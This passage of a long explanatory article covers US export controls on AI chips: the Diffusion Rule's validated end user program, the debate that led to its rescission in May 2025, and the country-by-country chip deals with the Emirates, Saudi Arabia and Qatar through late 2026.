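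A VEU could not let anyone use its chips for D:5 countries' military or intelligence work, or for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance (paragraph 9). It needed BIS's permission to train a model above the control threshold outside Tier 1, or to rent chips for such training to a company headquartered outside Tier 1 (paragraph 7). The rules allowed smaller amounts of further training on an existing model. VEUs could also rent out chips for running finished models, as long as BIS had not restricted the same business inside the United States. A Chinese retailer could therefore have run a customer-service chatbot on a VEU's chips in Abu Dhabi.

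The training ban depended heavily on the operator's cooperation. A national VEU with its full 2027 allowance of about 320,000 H100s could have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about nine days if it ran the chips at 40% of their 16-bit speed. Only its agreement with BIS would have prevented it from doing so.

Only paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 had the later deadline of January 2026, and applicants just had to certify that they would comply by then. These paragraphs covered buildings, computer networks and staff, which probably needed the most preparation. A national VEU could have installed nearly 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 without having passed the annual security audit. BIS could have asked a national applicant in a risky location for earlier safeguards, but the guidelines did not require them.

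### Approval and inspection

BIS promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days and could not demand anything beyond the published guidelines as a condition of approval. It made no such promises to national applicants. It could add requirements depending on the location and seek assurances from the host government before approving an application. The rule is inconsistent about whether these assurances were required. Its section on applications makes them optional, while paragraph 12 of the guidelines makes a national VEU eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States. A company could therefore have met every security requirement and still been denied national status because of a diplomatic dispute.

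An approved universal VEU had to notify BIS 180 days before the first delivery to a new data center. It did not need new approval, though BIS could impose a license requirement or extra conditions when the company entered a new country. If BIS rejected an application for either status, the company could still apply for ordinary licenses.

Both kinds of VEU had to report twice a year on the chips they had received. They also had to give a full count of the chips for each facility, including chips that had failed or that they had sold (paragraph 10). They had to keep records for five years, give US inspectors access to those records and to their facilities, and tell BIS if they broke any requirement (paragraph 11).

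BIS could have checked the number of chips fairly well. Companies that reexported chips to a VEU had to report the quantities and their value, and BIS could compare these figures with the buyer's own inventory. Inspectors could also count the chips on site. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long the chips took to respond to a signal from a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds, round trip, can be at most 500 kilometers from the server. A slower response would not prove that the chip had moved, because networks often cause delays. The test also works only if the operator cannot have another machine respond in the chip's place.

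Checking what customers did with the chips would have been harder. National VEUs had to give BIS lists of their customers, but universal VEUs did not. The rule published in the Federal Register three months earlier had required all approved data centers to list their customers and describe how each was using the computing power, but the January rule dropped the descriptions.

An operator could have enforced part of the training ban with its billing records. At full speed, 1,000 H100s can perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than a tenth of the threshold. The operator could therefore have cleared most customers without looking at their data and examined only the few largest. Billing records would not have shown whether a smaller customer was working for a foreign military, or whether a large one had divided a training run among several providers.

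### Losing the status

A company that broke the rules could have lost its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could also have denied it further chips or imposed the ordinary penalties for export violations (paragraph 19). BIS had already removed companies from the older VEU program through *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, a rule that took effect in December 2024.

Revocation would have stopped new deliveries, but the guidelines contained no procedure for recovering chips already installed. The threat was therefore strongest against a company that still expected many more chips. The rising allowance strengthened the threat, because a national VEU that had installed its full 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 could expect another 220,000 by 2027 if it kept its status. BIS had set no allowance for later years, so the company would have had less to lose as 2027 approached.

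Universal VEUs had different incentives from national VEUs. An American cloud company could have lost its easy access to Tier 2 markets, but it could still have bought as many chips as it wanted at home. It would also have remained within reach of American courts and fines, unlike some national VEUs.

### Cost and uptake

BIS never published an estimate of what compliance would cost. In the January rule it estimated only the paperwork, expecting 800 additional filings and assuming an average of 29.6 minutes for each one made through its licensing system. That average covers all kinds of export applications, so it is a poor guide to the time needed for one that includes a cybersecurity plan, a staff vetting plan and details of the whole group's dealings with Chinese companies. It also doesn't include the cost of carrying out those plans.

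Some requirements, such as guard patrols and windowless server rooms, would have cost little compared with tens of thousands of chips. Replacing Chinese network equipment or changing a parent company's investments could have cost much more. Many costs would have been about the same for a data center with 5,000 chips as for one with 100,000, which favored large operators. American cloud companies that already sold to federal agencies also had an advantage because they knew the FedRAMP standards. A state-linked company in Tier 2 might have had more trouble with the ban on military ties than with any technical requirement.

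It is unclear whether any company obtained universal or national status. Companies could apply as soon as BIS published the rule. The government prepared for shipments to approved buyers by creating filing codes for both kinds of VEU, which *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) announced to exporters, but the codes do not show that anyone used them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. After that, companies that had not yet applied had little reason to spend money on qualifying.

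The Code of Federal Regulations nevertheless still contained the *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* in late August 2026. By then BIS had authorized shipments to the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 through a separate license exception, which the Code lists as expiring on April 6, 2027.

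## Why the rule was dropped in May 2025

As the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date of May 15, 2025 approached, the administration that wrote it had been out of office for almost four months. Companies, foreign governments and think tanks had spent that time urging the new administration to scrap, rewrite or keep the rule. Critics mostly complained about the ranking of allies, the quotas and the paperwork. Few opposed restricting China or rejected every condition on chip sales.

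### How far the critics accepted conditions

NVIDIA came closest to rejecting the whole idea of the rule. Its vice president Ned Finkle wrote in January 2025 that the government had "wisely refrained" from dictating how companies design and sell mainstream computers. He said the rule would do nothing for security because it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. He exaggerated, because BIS had exempted most sales of powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

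Other companies accepted some controls. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, attacked a near-final draft of the rule on January 5 in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025). He agreed that the United States must control the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, as well as the development of frontier models abroad. He proposed that the government find out who controls the very largest data centers and who their customers are, which would still be a condition, but a much narrower one. Glueck argued that nobody could secretly assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, because they use too much power. He also pointed out that a cloud company keeps the chips it rents out, so its customers cannot smuggle them. This answers worries about smuggling well, but a Chinese customer can still train a model on rented chips.

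### Ranking allies

The European Commission objected the day BIS announced the rule. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said the EU should be able to buy American AI chips "without limitations" and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Members of the European Parliament complained that the tiers divided the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, objected that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that India and Israel also complained about being excluded from the top group.

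Critics found the selection arbitrary. In a second post, *America Last* (2025), Glueck noted that Israel was in the same tier as Yemen. He also wrote that Switzerland and Poland had disappeared from a draft list of 20 favored countries within two weeks, without explanation. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) asked BIS to use its existing Country Groups instead. SIA said more than 20 NATO allies were in Tier 2, but the correct number is 19.

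### Quotas and paperwork

SIA complained that India and Luxembourg had the same quota. It also expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors, and warned that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's quota. BIS had anticipated some of this, so it required purchase orders and didn't count validated end users' chips toward the quotas. SIA disliked the validated end user program too, because it thought universal status would leave the market to a few large cloud companies.

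Fixed limits would also have become tighter as chips improved. Some SIA members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years. At that rate, the low-volume exception, which covered about 1,700 H100s a year, would have covered only about 425 of the newer chips two years later.

Another complaint concerned chip factories. In a separate rule the same week, BIS told them to presume that most advanced logic wafers were meant for AI chips. SIA argued that a wafer's computing power would count against quotas repeatedly as the wafer moved between factories, so countries that make or package chips would exceed their limits even if they had few AI computers. The exception for manufacturers should have prevented much of this, but SIA considered it too narrow because it left out activities such as repair.

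SIA also doubted that BIS had enough staff to run the system. Glueck's main complaint about compliance concerned FedRAMP High, the security standard for validated end users. He said the overwhelming majority of commercial data centers did not meet it and had no reason to. One of its controls requires a site under US jurisdiction, so he said no data center abroad complied. If BIS had enforced that control literally, no foreign site could have qualified as a validated end user.

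Glueck's objection to the percentage limits on American cloud companies was weaker. The rule allowed a company to put 25% of its computing power in Tier 2, but only 7% in any one country. A company could have spread its 25% across as many Tier 2 countries as it liked, but Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the limits reduced 143 countries to three and a half. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the 7% limit added little security beyond the 25% cap and the other requirements, which was a better reason to drop it.

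Industry also objected to how BIS had made the rule. John Neuffer, SIA's president, said in the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that the government was rushing the rule out days before a presidential transition without meaningful advice from industry. Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw it and start again with a proposed rule that companies could comment on before it took effect.

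### The case for keeping the rule

The Biden administration presented the rule as a way to spread American technology safely. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, said it would help build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*, the White House said that AI should not move offshore and the world's AI should run "on American rails". *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by Lennart Heim of RAND, examines whether export controls can create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States.

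The Carnegie Endowment described the rule as a compromise between three goals: controlling powerful AI, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing. It warned that repeal would only shift chip smuggling from one region to another. Smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and new controls in Southeast Asia might push it to India or Latin America. Carnegie argued that a worldwide license requirement would avoid the need to keep extending controls to new regions.

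Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made a similar point about shell companies in *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It also argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build data centers at full speed both at home and abroad, and that some foreign governments were offering large investments and plenty of energy. It warned that without controls, Americans might depend on foreign data centers within three to five years.

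The shortage also weakens the industry's claim that the rule would reduce its sales. If a manufacturer can sell every chip it makes, a limit on foreign buyers mainly changes who gets the chips. That would have benefited Anthropic, which needs many chips in the United States, just as NVIDIA and Oracle stood to gain from unrestricted sales abroad. The industry's argument would have become stronger once supply caught up with demand.

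*Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's security aims but acknowledged that its complexity had worried partners. It recommended limiting chip access for countries that could overtake the United States in AI, naming Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and giving everyone else easy access to small quantities. If the administration weakened the protections for model weights, CNAS wanted cloud providers to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model.

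CNAS and Anthropic warned that a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Anthropic wanted the deadlines to stay in place even if BIS revised the rule.

Defenders of the rule accepted several of the objections to its tiers. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to add Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU to the favored group, raise India's quota and make clear that a country could negotiate a move to a higher tier. Anthropic also wanted countries with strong security and export controls to be able to move up.

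Both, however, wanted stricter terms for small orders than BIS had set. The Carnegie Endowment suggested lowering the license-free limit from 1,700 H100s to about 300, because a buyer could get around the limit by setting up several companies. It suggested then doubling the limit each year for three years, which would have brought it to about 2,400, above the rule's 1,700.

### Would refused buyers turn to Chinese chips?

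Glueck predicted that countries unable to get enough American chips would "simply go elsewhere". SIA expected foreign customers to choose other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure products. Breaking Defense (2025) compared the chip market to the drone market, which Chinese companies arguably came to dominate after the United States restricted its own exports. The comparison holds only if China could produce AI chips in similar abundance.

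The figures in Anthropic's comment show how Huawei's best chip compared with Nvidia's in April 2025.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Power (watts) | Trillions of operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (newest model) | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

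Matching one GB200 would have taken 3.2 of the Huawei chips, which together would have used about 2,400 watts, twice as much power as the GB200. Glueck argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That is possible where electricity is cheap, as in the Gulf, but only if the supplier has chips to spare.

Huawei had few AI chips to export. According to Anthropic, only about 20% of its Ascend 910B chips came out of the factory without defects, and the Institute for Progress put China's total output of AI chips at 1–4% of the American level. Steptoe put China's total computing capacity at about a tenth of America's, a higher share probably because it includes the American chips China already had.

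Chinese companies' purchases also suggest that foreign buyers were unlikely to prefer Huawei's chips. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before the Trump administration restricted those chips in April 2025.

The two sides drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had impressed the industry in January. Glueck took it as evidence that careful training could make up for weaker hardware. Anthropic noted that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and quoted its founder as saying that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint. Anthropic also cited an estimate that since late 2021 the computing power used to train leading models had grown fivefold a year at American companies but only threefold at Chinese ones. At those rates, the gap would have widened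 by a factor of 4.6 after three years.

The rule would also have restricted the customers that Huawei was least able to supply. Small buyers would have needed no license, and most data centers were far below the national quota of about 50,000 H100s. Only a country or company planning to buy a very large number of chips would have reached its limit. Matching another 50,000 H100s beyond the quota would have taken about 63,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

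But buyers could have turned to China in other ways. SIA gave examples of Chinese cloud companies expanding abroad, including a new Huawei data center in Egypt. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggested that the rule might push Tier 2 countries toward open models, because US controls would not apply to published model weights. China could then gain influence through models such as DeepSeek's without exporting many chips.

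The substitution argument is strongest over the longer term. Glueck thought frustrated foreign buyers would finance China's chip industry in place of the government. The Carnegie Endowment, which supported a revised rule, also thought excessive restrictions could cause a surge in Chinese competition. The Institute for Progress's low forecast for Chinese production in 2026 suggests such a surge would not have happened quickly. Events up to late 2026 cannot show whether the rule would have had this effect, because BIS never refused a buyer under it.

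### The announcement of May 2025

Two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would repeal and replace the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS gave no date for the replacement.

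BIS's stated reasons match the objections to paperwork and to ranking allies. It did not mention the quotas or the risk that buyers would turn to China, and it did not give up conditions on access. Kessler said the administration would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries". He made the announcement in the same week as the first Gulf agreements on chips. The administration probably also wanted more freedom to bargain than published limits allowed.

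BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, all of them concerned with China. They set no quotas and explained how existing rules applied.

In *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, store or service an item if they know someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed these chips with American software or made them with equipment derived from American technology. In that case, sending the design to the factory and sending the finished chips back would each have required a license, which the companies had probably not obtained.

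The warning applied to every advanced AI chip from a company based in China or another D:5 country. BIS told prospective users to confirm with the supplier that the necessary licenses existed, and made an exception only for testing a chip's capabilities. Steptoe notes that the guidance exposed companies anywhere in the world to penalties, even if no American took part. This made refusing American terms riskier, because a buyer who chose Huawei could lose access to other American technology.

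In the second document, BIS warned that a seller might need a license if it knew a buyer would use its chips to train AI for a company based in a D:5 country or Macau. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that this applied when the seller also knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same test applied to Americans who helped with the training. Knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller could not protect itself by refusing to ask. BIS could also put a foreign company on the Entity List for such training, even if the company had broken no rule.

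**Smuggling.** The third document listed 11 warning signs and seven recommended checks, according to the risk-intelligence company Kharon. A residential delivery address was one warning sign, and a customer's refusal to answer questions could be another. Sellers were also advised to check whether a data center could house the chips ordered for it. Much of the work of detecting smugglers therefore fell to sellers.

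### Eighteen months without enforcement

Removing the regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations required a new rule, not just a press release, and BIS did not publish one until November 19, 2026. In the PDF of its announcement, dated May 12, 2025, BIS wrote that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, but on the web page, dated May 13, it wrote that the department had "announced" one. Commerce later confirmed that it had only begun the process.

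The law firm Baker McKenzie advised exporters in May 2025 that the older rules appeared to apply again and that the control on model weights had effectively disappeared. The rule's new license exceptions no longer applied either, so an exporter took a risk by using one for a sale that had needed a license before 2025, even though the exception was still in the published regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 whether the Commerce Department could suspend the rule this way without notifying Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, responded in May 2026 with *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can vote to overturn them. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion while it prepared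 a repeal.

GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet ready for review, but treated the order not to enforce the rule as a separate, final decision. The order applied to every exporter and was not a draft or a proposal open to comment. GAO concluded that the order was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

The decision made exporters' legal position less certain, though it did not restart enforcement. Suppose a company had shipped 5,000 H100s to a Malaysian buyer without a license in September 2025. The older rules allowed the sale, but the regulations as published did not, because the order was well above the low-volume limit. The government has five years to bring a case, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, so it could have prosecuted this sale until September 2030, under a different president. The company could have argued that it relied on the press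 release. Pillsbury also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which might have affected anyone who later resold or serviced the chips. The firm advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, even though BIS had told its staff to ignore it.

BIS came close to resolving the matter earlier, when it sent a final rule for White House review on February 26, 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the project as a partial repeal of the Diffusion Rule, with a "more streamlined framework" to follow. BIS withdrew the rule on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

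In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the controls from before 2025 were still in force. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by July BIS planned to formally repeal the rule by the end of September, but BIS missed that date too.

Countries such as Poland and India were free of the quotas in practice, but they did not know whether the rule's replacement would restore them. The administration had promised "much simpler" terms without saying what they would be. Malaysia and Thailand had particular reason to worry, because the Carnegie Endowment had reported days before the announcement that officials seemed ready to impose new controls on both. Steptoe saw an opportunity for countries outside the old Tier 1 to negotiate better access, perhaps as part of the trade talks then under way. They would have to negotiate without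 published criteria, because the offer of a larger quota in return for government assurances had lapsed with the rule.

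## Chip deals negotiated country by country, 2025 to 2026

After dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated chip sales separately with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. All three had needed licenses since 2023, so Washington could offer them access to chips that other countries, such as Malaysia, already had. This kind of bargaining predated the administration. In 2023 and 2024, the Emirati company G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and investments to get American technology.

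### Microsoft and G42

G42, an AI holding company founded in 2018, is chaired by its controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the Emirates' national security adviser. Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data-center equipment, and G42 had extensive links to Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. After the New York Times reported on these ties in November 2023, G42 announced it was cutting them. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, as Lim (2024) recounts in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*. Fortune (2023) reported that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware. By April 2024, G42 was also selling its stakes in Chinese companies in return for assured access to technology such as Nvidia's chips.

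That month Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2024) also described a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" covering compliance with trade and security laws and the responsible use of AI. Despite its name, the agreement was between the two companies, which developed it in close consultation with both governments. According to a New York Times report cited by Fast Company Middle East, G42 also agreed to remove the Chinese equipment it already used.

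The White House adviser Tarun Chhabra called Microsoft's partnership with G42 a positive development because it gave G42 an alternative to Huawei. The partnership also gave the United States more supervision than an ordinary export license does, since Microsoft could follow G42's conduct from a seat on its board. However, Microsoft stood to profit from G42's growth, so it was hardly neutral.

G42 began making its concessions before it had the chips it wanted, which protected Washington from G42 taking the chips and then breaking its promise. Giving up Huawei also left G42 with a worse alternative to American technology, so withholding chips later would have hurt it more.

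Microsoft became an important buyer of chips for the Emirates. Under its earlier licenses, with strict cybersecurity and national security conditions, it brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s. In September 2025 it became the first company to get licenses from the Trump administration to ship AI processors there, for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft based these equivalents on 16-bit speed, the two amounts together equal about 25,800 H100s, roughly half the quota that the Diffusion Rule gave each Tier 2 country.

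### The Emirates, May to November 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week that BIS announced it would drop the rule. In Abu Dhabi he attended the unveiling of a planned 1-gigawatt data center, the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and named G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. Nvidia's GB200 chip uses about 1,200 watts, so 1 gigawatt could power at most 830,000 of them, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are included. Under the rule, even as a validated end user, G42 could have installed the equivalent of only about 127,000 GB200s in the Emirates by 2027.

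In return, the Emirates committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology", according to a White House statement quoted by The Cipher Brief. The White House also said the Emirates would invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The Diffusion Rule's percentage limits on American cloud companies had similarly linked growth abroad to growth at home, but under this deal foreign investors would help pay for the American data centers.

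The administration had not yet disclosed crucial terms of the Gulf deals and might not have decided them, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. A group of Democratic senators asked the administration to allow more scrutiny. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* cited the Gulf states' ambivalent ties to the United States as a reason for concern, but noted that the states could supply the capital and energy that American AI companies needed.

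The campus had no confirmed American tenants by early September 2025. G42 was negotiating with Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, with Google and Microsoft furthest along, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). G42 also wanted chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. Buying from them would have made G42 less dependent on Nvidia, but it would still have depended on the US government because all three companies are American.

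The Commerce Department authorized the first large sales to G42 in November 2025, six months after the agreement. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 and apparently the same number for Humain, a Saudi company. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance. The department was still "engaging with the companies" about these requirements, so it may have announced the approvals before settling the details.

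The GB300 is a newer version of the GB200. If it is only as fast as the older chip, 35,000 of them have a TPP of

35,000 × 40,000 = 1,400,000,000,

which equals about 88,000 H100s. G42 alone could thus buy almost 1.8 times as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule's basic quota gave the whole country through 2027. At 1,200 watts each, however, the chips would use only 42 megawatts, about 4% of the capacity of the campus's first phase.

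### The Emirates' new status in July 2026

BIS largely replaced this system of individual approvals when it published *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register (2026). From July 10, 2026, it moved the country out of the groups for missile and chemical or biological weapons concerns and into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners. Membership of A:5 usually removes the license requirement for AI chips. For the Emirates, BIS removed it only for approved users:

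- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned companies.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips they can buy. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS promised to assess each applicant's track record and ability to comply, along with American security and foreign policy interests. It did not publish a list of security requirements like the one for validated end users.

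The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, a phrase BIS did not define, they must apply again to keep it. In September 2026 G42's executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States.

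American ownership would put G42 more firmly within reach of American courts and fines, which would address one of the main problems with enforcing conditions abroad. It would not prevent diversion, because an American-owned data center can still rent chips to the wrong customer. The deadline also puts limited pressure on G42, because the company has almost nine months to buy as many chips as its suppliers will sell it, and the rule has no procedure for taking them back if the approval expires.

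Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that BIS gave up the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. Their best example is the limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers, which were part of the export licenses and stopped applying once the buyers no longer needed licenses. BIS kept its general rules on forbidden users and uses, which still require a license in cases such as chips that a seller knows will serve the Chinese military. But those rules do not require guards, audits or regular reports.

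Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed the criticism, calling some of the commentary inaccurate and saying the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS also noted that it keeps an export control officer in the Emirates. In November 2026, it tightened the rules for sales to third-party data centers abroad (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The change may restore some of the limits on remote access.

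BIS justified the new status by citing the Emirates' progress on export controls, investment in the United States, and the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran. The Hindustan Times headlined its 2026 article *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. The UAE Embassy also links the decision to the two countries' growing defense partnership. Rewarding an ally for its help in a war gives it no new obligation to protect the chips, though it may be good diplomacy. Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

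The new status may matter less in practice than on paper. When Leber and colleagues wrote in August 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of its chips. They expected the war to slow construction and thought G42 had less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 GB300 chips, and in November the US government authorized almost twice that number. During Trump's visit the kingdom also promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, far more than the chips would cost.

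In October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 1,200 watts per chip, 84 megawatts could power at most 70,000 chips, twice the number authorized in 2025, so Humain may need further approvals. With an American customer, the computing power is less likely to go to a Chinese company. But if Humain runs the data center, the United States still depends on a Saudi state company to guard the chips and any model weights stored there.

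The July 2026 change in the Emirates' status did not extend to Saudi Arabia, though Leber and colleagues expected the Saudis to ask for a similar arrangement.

### Qatar

Qatar got its chip agreement on November 23, 2026, a year and a half after Trump's visit. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the government's official term for AI since September 2026. Up to 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The department valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars.

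The security requirements cover physical and remote access to the chips. They also include "Know Your Customer" rules, which normally require an operator to identify its customers before serving them. BIS will monitor compliance. The department did not publish the detailed standards or the penalties for breaking them.

It also did not specify which chips Qatar may buy. 300,000 H100s would have six times the computing power allowed under a Tier 2 country's basic quota, and 300,000 GB200s would have 15 times the quota. Chips released by 2028 will probably be faster still. BIS had avoided this problem in the Diffusion Rule by setting its limits in TPP.

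If QAI's share of 100,000 chips were all GB200s, it would equal about 253,000 H100s, fewer than the roughly 320,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have let an approved national company install by 2027. The larger share for American operators is probably the deal's strongest security feature, because these companies could lose far more in the United States than they would earn from one Qatari data center.

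The Commerce Department linked the deal to a May 2025 partnership agreement, which it valued at at least $1.2 trillion, including investments in the United States. That is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, so it can only be a long-term target. The department did not make the chips conditional on any particular investment. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reports that the two governments signed an agreement and a memorandum of understanding that together covered AI and critical minerals.

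A week later Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). This was a company's sales plan, unlike the Qatari agreement between governments.

The table compares the three Gulf arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
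| Chips authorized or promised | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 in 2025; no stated limit for approved users since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain in 2025 | Up to 300,000 through 2028, model not stated |
| Operators | G42, Core42, government agencies and eight American companies | Humain | QAI for 100,000 chips, American companies for 200,000 |
| Published security terms | General rules on users and uses; screening of new applicants | Unspecified security and reporting requirements | Physical and remote access, customer screening, BIS monitoring |
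| Investment linked to the relationship | American data centers at least as large as those in the Emirates | $600 billion in the United States | Economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion, including investment |
| Deliveries | First batch to G42 by August 2026, besides Microsoft's own chips | No official figure | No official figure |

### The worldwide draft of early 2026

In early 2026 the administration considered turning this kind of bargaining into a general system. Press reports described a draft rule that would have required licenses worldwide, with lighter terms for small purchases than for huge data centers, and with foreign investment in the United States as a possible condition. The Diffusion Rule had also set lighter terms for small orders, but it had not made investment a condition.

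The draft never took effect. It may have been the rule that BIS sent to the White House for review in late February and withdrew on March 13. The dates fit, but the government did not publish that rule's text. In July BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that it was still enforcing the chip license requirement only for the older list of countries and for companies based in embargoed countries. The November 2026 rule added five countries to that list, far short of worldwide licensing.

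Washington therefore still negotiates investment case by case, though it is an odd condition for chip exports. The government can check fairly easily whether a fund has paid for an American data center, but that doesn't show who uses the chips in the Gulf. The investment may also be a small concession, because a wealth fund looking for profitable assets might have made it anyway. The main security benefit is indirect. A country with large American holdings has more to lose if relations break down, though the United States would also hurt itself by driving those investors away.

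### What remains secret

The maximum quantities and permitted recipients in the November 2025 approvals and the Qatari deal are public, as is the full text of the July 2026 rule for the Emirates. US law generally keeps the conditions in individual licenses confidential, and the full text of Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 is also private. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether "rigorous" means the windowless server rooms and annual audits that BIS wanted from validated end users, or something much weaker.

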